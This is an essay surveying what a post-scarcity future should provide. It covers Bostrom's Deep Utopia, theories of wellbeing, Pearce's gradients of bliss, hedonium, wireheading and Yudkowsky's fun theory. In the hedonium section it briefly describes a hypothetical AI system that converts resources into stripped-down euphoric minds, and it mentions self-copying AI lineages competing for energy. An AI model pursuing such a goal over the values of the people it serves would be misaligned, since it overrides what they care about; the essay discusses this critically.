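# What a future without scarcity should provide: fun, bliss, the sublime and the specification of value

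## What is left to decide when scarcity ends

In a post-scarcity society, material goods and services are so abundant that nobody lacks them. Writers on ethics and the long-term future ask what such a society ought to do with its abundance. Once food, shelter, medicine and energy cost next to nothing, people must still decide what to bring about with their enormous resources, such as bliss, adventure, religious ecstasy or whatever each person wants. These aims compete for the same matter and energy, and someone who holds one of them may regard a future built on another as close to worthless.

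The dream of plenty is old. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, the philosopher Nick Bostrom mentions the Land of Cockayne, a mythical country of endless food and rest. A medieval peasant would have thought that paradise enough, but many people now have full fridges and free weekends and don't think they live in utopia. The present world would plainly be better without childhood leukaemia, but Bostrom finds that after enough such improvements, it becomes hard to imagine a result that one would want to live in oneself, let alone one that would suit everybody else. Yet he expects that, if things go well, someone will have to decide what that future should be.

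### From abundance to redesigned minds

How much there is to decide depends on how far the abundance goes. In a merely post-scarcity society nobody goes hungry, but people must still exercise to get fit and study to read Greek. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) describes a further, "post-instrumental" condition in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), in a review, cites two of the book's examples: tiny machines that condition the body during sleep, and AI-directed brain editing that adds a new skill without any study. Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, which is losing one's job to a machine, from deep redundancy, which is losing the reason even to exercise or study.

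Bostrom adds that human nature would become malleable. As long as it stays fixed, planners can ask what suits people as they are, and someone bored by a long holiday needs a better holiday. Once people can edit what their brains enjoy and want, that person could instead become someone who does not get bored. "Give people what they want" is then an incomplete answer, because someone also has to choose what people will want.

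Some things would still be scarce. Two billionaires cannot both own the longest yacht in the world, and nobody can control other people without those people losing some control themselves. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), thinks that Bostrom gives such limits too little weight. He argues that an AI system that can copy itself and pass on its traits starts a lineage. If its descendants multiply faster than they die, the lineage grows exponentially, while the energy within reach stays finite even for a civilisation spreading at 99.99% of the speed of light. Eventually everyone has to compete for resources, including those with no interest in reproducing. Schwitzgebel allows that evolution often rewards cooperation, but guesses that a future without this kind of competition would be unstable.

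The argument depends heavily on that guess. A society able to redesign minds might also be able to restrict copying, and then the race would not start. Resources are finite either way, so choosing between good lives involves a trade-off, because a star's worth of energy that powers one sort is not available for another.

A resident of a world without scarcity might have a century to spend. She will stay healthy, and nobody depends on her or needs her to work. She can have any environment (a coral reef, a city, a mountain range built for the purpose) and any state of mind, for an afternoon or the whole time. She can also alter her mind to change what she enjoys or wants. What would be the best use of the century?

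### Intrinsic value and wellbeing

Most of the reasons people now give for what they do will not help anyone decide what to do once scarcity ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) follows such reasons back to their source. Helping someone in need is good because it meets the need, and meeting the need is good perhaps because it pleases the person. If we keep asking why, at some point we can only reply that the thing just is good. That thing has intrinsic value, or value for its own sake. Things earlier in the chain may have only instrumental value, because they lead to something else that is good. In a post-instrumental world, technology can directly supply whatever is at the end of the chain, so anything that was good only as a means loses its point.

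G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher of the early twentieth century, proposed testing whether something is good in itself by imagining it existing in complete isolation and asking whether it would still be good. He used the test to argue against the view that only pleasure matters. He thought it absurd to prefer a world containing nothing but pleasure to one with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and beauty. Moore was only imagining these worlds, but people who could build minds and environments to order could actually make the one containing only pleasure.

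Other philosophers have written long lists of ends. William Frankena's includes pleasures and satisfactions, beatitude, knowledge, aesthetic experience, friendship, experiences of achievement, freedom, and adventure and novelty. Almost everything anyone proposes to give the resident is on that list, so the disagreement is largely over which items belong there and how much each one matters.

Wellbeing is what is good *for* someone, which is narrower than goodness in general. Roger Crisp explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* that the serenity of a Vermeer is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted theories of wellbeing into three families that philosophers still use.

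Hedonists identify wellbeing with the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, one of the founders of utilitarianism, measured a pleasure chiefly by its duration and intensity. Crisp illustrates a standard objection with a soul that may choose between eighty years of rich human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which feels a faint pleasure for as long as the soul likes. If only duration and intensity count, a long enough oyster life must be better, yet many people would refuse it at any length. J. S. Mill answered this kind of objection by arguing that pleasures also differ in quality, so that reading Shakespeare outranks any amount of basic animal pleasure. But this quality is hard to define. Duration and intensity already cover extra pleasantness, and if the quality is something like nobility, then something besides pleasure seems to be making the life better. Crisp does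 not think the oyster example settles the matter, since some people would accept that a long enough oyster life is preferable.

According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Parfit describes a difficult case for these theories, an addictive drug that gives no pleasure. The addict wakes every morning with a very strong desire for an injection and always has one to hand, so the desire never has time to become painful. If we add up the satisfied desires, weighted by strength, the addiction has made the person's life better. Parfit finds this implausible and counts only "global" preferences, those about one's life as a whole or some large part of it. Hardly anyone has a global preference for being an addict. This restriction works for people as they are, but it looks much less secure once minds can be redesigned, because a designer who can install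 the morning craving can also install a global preference for being an addict.

Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. Desire theorists say that deception is bad for people because they don't want to be deceived, whereas list theorists say that people don't want to be deceived because it is bad for them. John Rawls imagined a man who could do important mathematics but prefers to count blades of grass. A desire theorist may have to call this the best life for him, but a list theorist does not. List theories can be accused of elitism, however, because they imply that a thing can benefit someone who neither wants nor enjoys it. Some philosophers therefore adopt a hybrid theory, in which the listed goods benefit only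 people who also enjoy or want them.

Someone who wants to help a stranger today rarely needs to know which account of wellbeing is right, because money, schooling and medicine tend to bring pleasure, satisfy desires and open the way to knowledge and friendship. In *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025), an essay on how hard a nearly ideal future is to reach, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill point out that the accounts agree only because of present conditions. A very advanced civilisation could make beings who live in bliss without friends or understanding, or beings whose every preference is satisfied but who feel very little. An objective list theorist might think that a cosmos full of blissful "happiness machines" had lost almost everything of value, while a hedonist might think that a cosmos of friendship, striving and art wasted enormous resources that could have run happiness machines.

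The two complaints rest on different assumptions. People in the striving world are presumably happy too, so the hedonist can call the difference a catastrophe only by assuming that the machines would yield far more pleasure from the same resources. The list theorist needs no such estimate, because most of the goods on the list are missing from the world with the machines. Ordinary decency does not remove the conflict between the two views. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people at any time, with war gone and Earth a natural paradise, and argue that even this could fall far short of what was possible. A mistaken view of wellbeing is one of several things that could cause that shortfall.

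### The experiences in dispute

Part of the disagreement concerns particular kinds of experience, and the words for them are hard to define. Pleasure can be defined as feeling good, and philosophers call how good or bad an experience feels its valence or hedonic tone. But Parfit denied that pleasures share any distinctive feeling. Quenching a fierce thirst, listening to music, solving a problem and knowing that one's child is happy have little in common, he thought, except that people want these experiences while having them. On the theory he called preference-hedonism, one state of mind is better than another if the person prefers it. Near the end of his life Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric, so on this theory the torment was the better state for him. An engineer told to maximise pleasure would need to know whether to produce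 euphoria or the states people prefer, even when those are painful.

Fun, in the ordinary sense, is light and playful enjoyment. Parfit compares a party, with eating, drinking, laughing, dancing and talking to friends, to an evening at home reading *King Lear*. He prefers *King Lear* and thinks it could be the better evening. He concedes that it stretches the word "pleasure" to say that the play gives more of it, and it would be even more of a stretch to say that the play is more fun.

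Fun theory uses the word "fun" much more broadly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, gave this name to an inquiry into what would make life worth living when all needs are easily met. LessWrong's *Fun Theory*, a reference page on the forum where Yudkowsky published the idea, counts love, learning, challenge, social interaction and aesthetic stimulation among the things a fulfilled life requires, along with pleasure. Watching *King Lear* easily fits this list, so a person can deny that tragedy is fun in the ordinary sense and still want it in a future designed by fun theorists.

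The sublime is an experience of vastness or power that overwhelms the mind, often with some fear in it. Burke, in *A Philosophical Enquiry into the Origin of our Ideas of the Sublime* (1757), describes its highest degree as astonishment, in which the object so fills the mind that a person can't attend to anything else or reason about what they see. He traced the feeling to terror and held that anything that can excite ideas of pain and danger is a source of the sublime. Danger close at hand is merely painful, but the idea of danger produces what the *Enquiry* calls "delight" in someone who is not actually in it. Burke chose that word because he thought the feeling too bound up with pain to be a positive pleasure. Sanderson's introductory essay *Ecstatic Experiences*, which refers readers to the theory of Immanuel Kant, the other classic theorist of the sublime, defines it without terror,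 as a perceptual encounter with what seems infinite in size or power.

On Burke's account, a perfectly safe world could still contain the sublime, because safety turns terror into delight. But people living there would need a vivid idea of danger, and it is not obvious how they would get one if they had never experienced danger.

Mystical experience is an experience, often of unity or loss of self, that seems to reveal a deep truth and is hard to put into words. The usual starting point is the American psychologist and philosopher William James, who gave four marks of it in *Lectures XVI and XVII* of *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902):

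- **Ineffability.** The person finds that words cannot convey the experience, much as nobody can explain being in love to someone who never has been.
- **Noetic quality.** The state seems to be one of knowledge as well as feeling, an insight into truths that ordinary reasoning does not reach.
- **Transiency.** It rarely lasts more than half an hour, or at most an hour or two.
- **Passivity.** People can prepare for it, but once it begins they feel as if their own will were suspended, sometimes as if a higher power held them.

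James calls a state mystical if it has ineffability and noetic quality, which transiency and passivity usually accompany. A state has noetic quality if it seems to the person to give knowledge, whether or not it does. James reports that people who breathe nitrous oxide feel that deeper and deeper truths are being revealed to them, and that any words they bring back turn out to be nonsense, though the sense of profound meaning remains.

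Pleasure is not one of the marks either. The writer J. A. Symonds, whom James quotes at length, suffered trances in which space, time and sensation fell away until only a bare, doubting self was left. He disliked them and was thankful when they ended. Under chloroform, he felt God streaming in like light, and when he woke he asked the surgeons why they had not let him die. James includes both states in his collection, though they would be at opposite ends of a scale of pleasure.

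The sublime and the mystical overlap, but each can occur without the other. Most of James's striking cases of mystical experience happened outdoors. In one, the German writer Malwida von Meysenbug knelt at the edge of the ocean and felt at one with everything. A storm at sea, though, can terrify and delight a spectator without bringing any sense of revelation, and Luther had his revelation while a fellow monk was reciting the Creed.

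James's time limit applies to minds that nobody has redesigned. In a world where human nature can be changed, the resident could ask for all of the about 877,000 hours in her century to be like the best one.

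## The view that the future should provide as much pleasure as possible

Ethical hedonists believe that only pleasure has value for its own sake and only pain, or displeasure, has the opposite, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* puts it. Few philosophers defend the view now. It looks stronger when the subject is a future in which people can redesign minds, and the argument for it there has three steps:

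1. Anyone who feels pleasure can tell that it is good, without needing an argument.
2. Nothing else is good for anyone if nobody feels anything.
3. Technology could make beings feel far better than any human has ever felt.

Most moral beliefs need arguments, and the arguments rarely settle much. But the philosopher Sharon Rawlette argues in *Precis of The Feeling of Value* that we can observe some basic moral facts, because we feel the goodness of pleasure directly. She is responding to the worry that people disagree about ethics even within one family and seem to have no objective way to find out who is right. Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, asks which ways of forming moral beliefs are reliable. He thinks we can tell that pleasure is good by attending to what it is like, just as we can tell that a sound has volume.

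The idea is easier to grasp with pain. In *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, Raal (2025) interviewed David Pearce, a British transhumanist (someone who wants to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology). Pearce holds that a person in agony can't doubt that the agony is bad. A sceptic might say that it is bad only from the sufferer's point of view. Pearce answers that if someone linked their brains, the sceptic would feel the badness too and act on it. But the sceptic would then also be in pain, so the experiment shows only that agony is bad for whoever has it, which the sceptic had already granted. To derive a duty to everyone, Pearce needs a further premise, that no person's point of view is special.

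Many people also find it plausible that something can benefit or harm a being only by affecting its experience. A library on a dead planet, for example, benefits nobody. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble argues that this "experience requirement" is the right motivation for hedonism. Pearce adds that people with severe depression tend to find life meaningless, whatever else they have, and that more pleasurable experiences seem more meaningful.

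This does not establish hedonism. Someone can agree that knowledge is worthless to a being that never feels anything, and still think that of two equally happy people, the one who understands the world is better off. A hedonist can reply that this belief comes from intuition, which is less reliable than observing one's own pleasure. But if intuition is unreliable here, we don't know whether knowledge is good in itself. Someone deciding what to do with a galaxy might then want to keep some knowledge in it, in case knowledge does have value of its own.

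### Gradients of bliss

Pearce does not expect abundance alone to make people much happier. In *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), a talk published on his website, HedWeb, he cites twin studies which suggest that each person's mood fluctuates around a partly heritable set-point. Good or bad fortune changes a person's mood for a while, but it then drifts back, a process psychologists call the hedonic treadmill. He thinks that eternal youth, unlimited wealth and immersive virtual reality might leave people about as happy, on average, as hunter-gatherers were. He admits that this is hard to prove, and his main evidence, suicide rates, is a crude measure of happiness.

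In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce (1995) proposes raising the hedonic set-point, the level of happiness to which people tend to return. He wants to abolish suffering in all sentient life, including animals, and replace it with "gradients of bliss". People would still feel better at some times than at others, but even their worst moments would be wonderful. He considers electrodes, drugs and genetic changes as means, and prefers genetic changes because otherwise everyone would need medication from birth.

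In a conversation with Raal, Pearce places present human feelings on a scale from −10 to +10 and imagines people whose scale runs from +70 to +100. If the scales are taken literally, a century at the bottom of the new one would contain seven times as much pleasure as a century of unbroken human peaks. But Pearce also says that +70 would be orders of magnitude richer than our peaks, which is far more than seven times, so the numbers are best taken as an illustration.

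The psychologist Daniel Gilbert objects to any pill for permanent happiness because emotions guide us like a compass, and a compass stuck on north is worthless. BLTC's *Life in the Far North*, another essay by Pearce, replies that we are guided by the differences between feelings, not by how high they are. Suppose that touching a hot stove feels like −8 today, an ordinary morning like +1 and a reunion with an old friend like +7. If 85 is added to each, they become 77, 86 and 92. The resident still has as much reason to avoid the stove and look forward to the reunion, because the gaps are the same. If all three were 100, her feelings would give her no reason to move her hand, and she couldn't learn from the experience, because no choice would ever feel better or worse than another.

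David Hume had much the same idea. In his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published posthumously in 1779, he suggested that animals could live in constant enjoyment and that thirst or weariness could prompt them through "a diminution of pleasure" instead of pain. Pearce cites hyperthymic people as evidence. They have unusually high set-points without being manic, and are happy nearly all the time but happier on some days than others. He describes them as energetic, productive and responsive to what happens around them. At the other extreme, some people with chronic depression spend their lives feeling worse than neutral, and the difference between bad days and worse ones still guides what they do.

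This is decent evidence that a mood far from the average can guide ordinary choices. It is weaker evidence about emergencies, since a hyperthymic person who touches a stove presumably still feels pain. Nobody knows whether a drop from 86 to 77 would make someone pull their hand away as fast as pain does.

Graded bliss could also preserve much of what a person cares about. Someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven can still prefer Mozart while enjoying both far more. Pearce argues that higher mood usually strengthens motivation and that prolonged low mood leads to helplessness. People who value knowledge or friendship for their own sake could therefore welcome his programme without becoming hedonists.

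Pearce (2017), in *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?*, calls himself a negative utilitarian and says that preventing pain should always come before creating pleasure, so he is not trying to maximise pleasure. He would walk away from Omelas, Ursula Le Guin's fictional city whose delights depend on the torment of one child. A classical utilitarian, who adds up pleasure and subtracts pain, would have to stay if the delights were great enough.

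### Hedonium

Someone who wants to maximise pleasure has reason to go much further than Pearce's programme. While the resident listens to Mozart, her brain is also following the melody, remembering the last performance and keeping her upright in her chair. All of this activity uses energy, and much of it may not be needed for pleasure. Hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resource. EA Forum's *Hedonium* traces the word to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman and notes that some people use "utilitronium" for the same thing.

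Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage quoted on Pablo Stafforini's page *Hedonium*, describes how an AI system whose final goal is pleasure might produce it. The system would run digital minds in states of euphoria and leave out whatever the euphoria did not require, such as memory, perception and language. It might simulate the minds coarsely, look up the results of common computations instead of repeating them, and let many minds share most of the same machinery.

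Total pleasure equals the amount of resources multiplied by the pleasure each unit yields. If, for illustration, the parts of a mind needed for pleasure used 1% of its energy, a civilisation that dropped the rest could run a hundred times as many of those parts. A full life would then have to feel a hundred times better to produce as much pleasure from the same energy.

A future designed to maximise pleasure may also leave out company. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future*, an essay opposing the maximisers, illustrates this with the online game *World of Warcraft*. A hundred players far apart each need one connection to the server, but if they all meet and every pair needs a connection too, that adds 4,950 more. Similarly, a thousand simulated people who all know each other need 999,000 mental models of one another, while a thousand solitary Robinson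 Crusoes need only model trees and rocks. The maximiser will leave out friendship if it doesn't produce enough extra pleasure to justify the extra computing.

Many people take the prospect of a happiness-maximising AI system filling the universe with hedonium as proof that hedonism is false. According to LessWrong, others who expect this outcome think it would be good. The economist F. Y. Edgeworth wrote in 1881 of souls realising "the maximum energy of pleasure, the Divine love of the universe".

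In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce presents the hedonist's view fairly. He thinks hedonium doesn't appeal to people partly because they expect to lose themselves in it, so the bliss wouldn't be theirs. Yet people rarely complain that an orgasm lasts too long or that they forget who they are during it. Pearce asks whether anyone should want such bliss to stop if it were far more intense and available indefinitely.

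The comparison helps address the loss of self but doesn't show that bliss is enough. People who enjoy losing themselves for a few minutes also expect to come back, and may value the experience partly as an episode in a life with other things in it.

Hedonium may also be impossible in the form Bostrom describes. Pearce doubts that digital computers could ever have unified experiences, and he told Raal that nobody knows what pure hedonium would be. A vast number of separate specks of pleasure might be very different from one large blissful mind. If pleasure needs memory or a sense of self, a maximiser will include only as much of them as the pleasure requires. If it is wrong about what pleasure requires, it could fill a galaxy with machinery that feels nothing.

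Pearce suggests a compromise in which a civilisation living by gradients of bliss occupies a small island in an ocean of hedonium. He expects that most people would not mind if distant matter were converted, just as they would not mind if someone turned a rock on the far side of the moon into hedonium. If the island used a billionth of the available resources, the maximiser would lose at most a billionth of the possible value. A strict maximiser would still count that as a loss, and would agree to it only to avoid a fight or because they doubted hedonism.

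### Wireheading without the wreckage

People can already attempt a cruder kind of uniform bliss through wireheading, which means producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain's reward system, without the activity that normally causes it. HedWeb's *Wirehead Hedonism* recounts the experiments that made the idea famous. In the 1950s, James Olds and his colleagues implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats press a lever for a pulse of current lasting less than a second. When the electrode was in the most rewarding places, rats pressed the lever up to 10,000 times an hour, kept going for a day and a night without rest, and crossed an electrified grid to reach it.

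Pearce infers that people never tire of pleasure itself, although they tire of every particular thing that gives it. But the rats' behaviour directly shows only that they kept *wanting* the pulse. According to the same essay, some researchers think that the dopamine system these electrodes stimulate mainly produces wanting, while opioid receptors elsewhere are more closely involved in pleasure. By 2025 Pearce himself was saying that "desire centers" is probably a better name than "pleasure centers". A rat that can't stop pressing a lever may be more like Parfit's addict, who has a craving and can always satisfy it, than like someone in ecstasy.

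Drug users also develop tolerance, so each dose does less, and withdrawal brings on something like the opposite of the feeling they wanted. Stimulants can also narrow a person's life, because they reinforce whatever the user is doing, and a few activities crowd out the rest. Very deep relaxation can leave people with little wish to do anything.

Some defenders of wireheading have proposed a design to avoid these problems. They distinguish three kinds of euphoria: a fast kind, as in excitement or hard exercise; a slow kind, as in a massage or a long hug; and a spiritual kind, which people seek through meditation, philosophy or psychedelics. Engineers would rewire the brain so that enjoying one kind for a while temporarily dulls the response to it and makes the next kind easier to reach. A person with this design might wake full of zest and work hard all morning, spend the afternoon in strange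 creative states with her friends, and relax deeply at night, which would leave her ready for zest again by morning.

The design makes use of tolerance. A drug user whose high wears off feels worse and takes more, but the resident's fading excitement leads into another good state. Since no state holds her for long, she doesn't get stuck pressing a lever, and she goes on learning and dealing with other people. She would still need Pearce's gradients, though, to tell good work from bad during the morning's excitement. The design is also only a diagram so far, because nobody knows how to link the three kinds of euphoria in this way or to stop the fast kind from distorting a person's judgement.

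Even a version that worked would strike many people as tawdry. Pearce blames the examples people think of, which are the lever-pressing rat and soma, the drug that keeps the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* docile. Rats have a poor reputation in our culture, and Huxley invented soma for a shallow, loveless society. Real drugs are also a poor guide, because they come with cravings, crashes and neglected children, and our disgust may be a response to those. Pearce expects engineered happiness to include empathy, beauty and awe. The Dalai Lama told a neuroscience congress in 2005 that if an electrode could safely remove negative emotions without impairing intelligence and the critical mind, he would be the first patient.

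People have also defended pains that hardly anyone would defend now. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* recounts that when anaesthesia arrived in the nineteenth century, the professor of obstetrics Charles Meigs described labour pains as a desirable and beneficial "manifestation of the life force".

This reply defends gradients of bliss well, since a life full of love and music isn't tawdry just because someone edited the genes behind it. It is a much weaker defence of hedonium, which contains no love or music. To defend hedonium, the hedonist has to say that our distaste for it is no guide to value, perhaps because evolution shaped that distaste to serve our genes. But evolution shaped our attraction to pleasure for the same reason, so the hedonist must then claim that we observe the goodness of pleasure directly.

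### Persons as containers

If only the amount of pleasure matters, it makes no difference whose pleasure it is. People then seem like replaceable containers, valuable only for the pleasure they hold. If someone could painlessly end the resident's life after forty years and use her resources to create a slightly happier person, a strict maximiser would have to approve, as long as nobody else minded.

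Pearce imagines a genie who offers to make one person's pleasure grow super-exponentially while another person's suffering grows exponentially. The pleasure soon exceeds the suffering, and the gap grows without limit, so a classical utilitarian must accept. Pearce calls the prospect obscene and would refuse.

*Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future* applies the objection to the far future. At present, anyone who wants more pleasure has to improve the lives of people and animals, because nothing else can feel it. Once people can build other containers for pleasure, the most efficient might be a simulation, run over and over, of the moment when a man who has just proposed hears "yes", or even an excitable butterfly sipping nectar. Maximising pleasure would then no longer involve giving anyone a happy life.

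A hedonist may answer that consciousness could require memory, plans and a sense of time, in which case only something like a life could contain pleasure. The essay compares this answer to that of someone who says GDP is what fundamentally matters, but agrees that we shouldn't pursue it if it stopped correlating with welfare. That person really cares about welfare. Likewise, anyone who would reject the looped proposal if it *were* possible already thinks that something besides pleasure matters. The hedonist could say instead that pleasure counts only as part of a life, but would then have to explain what a life adds, and might have to discount the pleasures of simpler animals.

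The more consistent hedonist accepts the loop and asks why we should value a person apart from everything she feels, when nobody values a jug for its own sake. Pearce, though not a maximiser, also questions whether there is an enduring self to preserve, and whether its continuity would matter ethically. A hedonist can add that people would live in fear in a society that replaced them. Pearce argues similarly against painlessly destroying a utopia to prevent a single pinprick, because dread of the destruction would be far worse than the pinprick.

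The appeal to fear fails if the victims never find out. Turning the charge back on the critics works against those who value bare existence, but few do. Most care about the courtship before the "yes" and the marriage after it, and the loop has neither. The hedonist must claim that courtship and marriage matter only for how they feel, and the experience requirement alone does not establish that.

### The resident's century

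Under Pearce's programme the resident keeps her friends, her tastes and her projects. She can study Greek, fail an exam and feel the failure as a drop in pleasure to 74. She can also spend years in virtual worlds. Once people have met their obligations in the real world, Pearce sees nothing wrong with their using an experience machine, which gives them any experience they like.

It is less clear why a hedonist should stop at gradients in her case. Pearce defends them mainly on practical grounds, because people need to notice danger, learn, work and raise children. In a post-instrumental world, machines can do all of that. Pearce concedes in *Life in the Far North* that people need a compass only until they arrive, and that they might eventually leave everything unpleasant or dull to machines and do without the dips. On purely hedonist grounds, the resident should then spend all 877,000 hours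 at the top of the scale, even if she learns no more Greek.

A strict maximiser would not give her the century at all if the energy that keeps her alive could produce more pleasure as hedonium.

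## Fun theory: novelty, challenge and self-direction

The resident at the top of Pearce's scale would never be bored, even though she
 discovered nothing. Fun theorists want her to have a century of things worth discovering and to enjoy discovering them, so they have to show that there would be enough to last. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky (2002) tried to show this for people who live indefinitely and become much smarter than anyone is now. Many people feared that such people would run out of things to do, and that the smartest would run out first.

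### A kind of fun that need not run out

The argument starts from the pleasure people take in solving a complex new problem. Such a problem has parts, which have parts of their own. Someone who picks up a scrambled Rubik's Cube with no idea how it works must discover sequences of turns that move a few pieces and leave the rest alone, then ways to combine those sequences, then a plan for the whole Cube. The second scrambled Cube is less fun because she already learned most of what she could from the first. To get the original pleasure back, she needs a new game, such as working out how to reverse the exact few turns a friend used to scramble the Cube.

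Endless fun of this kind therefore needs endless novelty. Yudkowsky rules out making one Rubik's Cube fun forever by switching off the solver's sense of repetition, so the problems have to be new to a solver who would notice repetition.

Intelligence seems to make the shortage worse. A clever person sees what two problems have in common, so solving one leaves less to learn from the other. A human who has mastered the ordinary Rubik's Cube might still be excited by a four-dimensional one, while a much smarter mind would recognise an old problem and lose interest. Yudkowsky accepts this, but points out that although humans get bored with tasks that could occupy an ape for years, they have gained whole classes of problem that no ape can understand. He infers that each step up in intelligence adds more interesting problems than it removes, and guesses that the supply grows exponentially as intelligence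 grows linearly.

He admits that he cannot prove it. The number of possible problem descriptions certainly grows exponentially with their length. Ten binary digits allow 1,024 descriptions, and twenty allow 1,048,576. But most of those might be gibberish, hopelessly hard, or restatements of old puzzles. To show that the *enjoyable* problems multiply too, he would have needed a mathematical theory of fun, which he did not have. His evidence is one comparison between apes and humans, which can't show whether a step beyond humans would add as much fun as the step from apes to humans did.

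*Complex Novelty* (2008) returns to the question and argues that much slower growth would be enough. Enjoyable problems lie between the trivial and the impossible. As people learn, some problems become too easy, but others come within reach. For example, it is easier to invent group theory, the algebra of symmetry, after solving a Rubik's Cube. Suppose the number of enjoyable problems grew only as N², where N is the size of a mind, while the number of describable ones grew as 2ᴺ. If each problem took a month, a mind of size 10 would have 100 enjoyable problems, enough for about eight years, and a mind of size 35 would have 1,225, enough for a century. So the argument doesn't need exponential growth, as long as minds keep growing and the new problems teach new things.

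Yudkowsky finds a hint in the theory of computation that new lessons never run out. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a fixed number of internal states. The Nth Busy Beaver number is the largest number of steps that a machine with N states can take before stopping, if it writes only 0s and 1s and starts on a blank tape. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and the fifth is 47,176,870. No program can compute the whole series. If one could, we could tell whether any machine would ever stop by checking whether it had stopped after the relevant number of steps, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every machine. The record-holding machines therefore seem to keep behaving in ways that no earlier insight covers.

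Yudkowsky calls this only suggestive. It supports the claim that mathematics has no finite summary, which is much weaker than the claim that anyone would enjoy the rest of it. He concedes that a person might not want to spend eternity on the odd behaviour of slightly larger Turing machines.

### Why the feelings must reach the subtasks

Few people would stay interested in abstract puzzles alone for a million years, so the 2002 essay adds emotion. Evolution gave humans strong feelings about food, sex and company. The number of possible food combinations is enormous but finite, and eating involves little accomplishment now that people don't have to catch their food first. A person whose mind had moved into a computer could eat a million bags of crisps without gaining weight, but Yudkowsky thinks this would be a very unenlightened use of the technology. He would rather attach feelings as strong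 as appetite to an expanding supply of problems. Social feelings could also be attached to multiplayer games that grow more complex as the players do.

The feelings have to attach to the subtasks as well as the goal. If a mathematician felt nothing during years of work on a proof and then one burst of pleasure on finishing it, it would be hard to say that she enjoyed mathematics. Appetite is a better model, because people enjoy the smell, the taste and the chewing, rather than just getting a pulse of pleasure in proportion to the calories. The mathematician might similarly feel tension rise as she neared each intermediate result, satisfaction when she reached it, and something larger when she finished the theorem. The rewarded steps must not come from a small fixed set, or they would become repetitive.

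A further difficulty is that a mind that can inspect itself completely might get bored with its own lowest level. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Carol, an ordinary human who has to carry out by hand every step of a program that runs a superintelligence having fun. Carol soon gets bored because she only ever sees the same few operations. He answers that the mind could exempt its lowest level from boredom, as humans already do, since nobody's visual cortex gets tired of processing images.

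He presents all this as sufficient for fun but not necessary. To answer the charge that a very long life must be dull, he needs only one kind of fun that lasts and that nobody has good reason to despise. He later calls emotional involvement in ever-new problems "necessary and sufficient" for an inexhaustible supply of acceptable fun, but he doesn't argue that it is necessary, and his purpose doesn't require it. The difference matters to anyone planning a society, because the weaker claim allows that music, friendship or contemplation might stay fun without ever-new problems, while the stronger one implies that people who rely on those alone will eventually run out of acceptable fun.

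He also concedes that a craving for puzzles would be arbitrary if someone installed it. But the human craving for fat is arbitrary too, and satisfying it is repetitive, so he considers replacing it with a craving for puzzles an improvement.

### The demands of the 2009 sequence

In December 2008 and January 2009, Yudkowsky replaced the essay with a series of posts. Alignment Forum's *The Fun Theory Sequence* lists 26, and his *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) condenses them into advice for imagining a world worth living in. The essay was mostly about how long fun could last, while the sequence is about what else a life would need. Yudkowsky recommends picturing a typical day for someone who has lived in the new world for some time, because never having to work again may not be much fun after two months.

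The first requirement is challenge in place of drudgery. Making a video game easier doesn't always make it better, and the same is true of a life, so the aim should be to remove dull work and leave room for absorbing work. Emergencies are an exception. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Yudkowsky holds that people who need rescuing should be rescued as fast as possible, even if the rescuers would find a slower rescue more interesting. Rescue therefore can't be anyone's lasting purpose, because a good enough world would eventually have nobody left to rescue.

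The world should also engage people's bodies and senses, which a windowless office does badly. Planners could make surroundings more like the savanna where humans evolved or alter bodies and brains to suit another rich environment.

What people do should have lasting consequences. According to *31 Laws of Fun*, a person could play one superb video game after another without ever having a life story, because nothing that happens in one game affects the next. A reader objected that players can learn from their games, talk about them and make friends or rivals through them. That seems right, so the complaint applies only to games that have no lasting effect on the player or anyone else.

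Yudkowsky thinks people should live by their own strength. Hunter-gatherers strung their own bows, wove their own baskets and whittled their own flutes, whereas most people now depend on tools they don't understand. He would like people in a good future to understand their tools and to grow more formidable with age. He also thinks making a discovery is much more fun than reading about it in a book. In *Devil's Offers* (2008) he suggested that a benevolent ruling power might be justified in banning standard textbooks in some fields, so that people would have to do their own science. One reader replied that their future selves would object furiously.

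Readers raised calmer objections when they discussed the idea again in *[SEQ RERUN] Living By Your Own Strength*. One doubted that our ancestors were so self-reliant, since men, women, children and slaves had divided the work among them. Another would rather buy tools from someone who makes them perfectly and get on with their life. The case for textbooks is also strong today, because nobody could reach the frontier of physics if they had to rediscover calculus on the way. It would be weaker in a post-instrumental world, because if machines had already reached the frontier, rediscovery might be the only kind of discovery left, and textbooks would spoil it.

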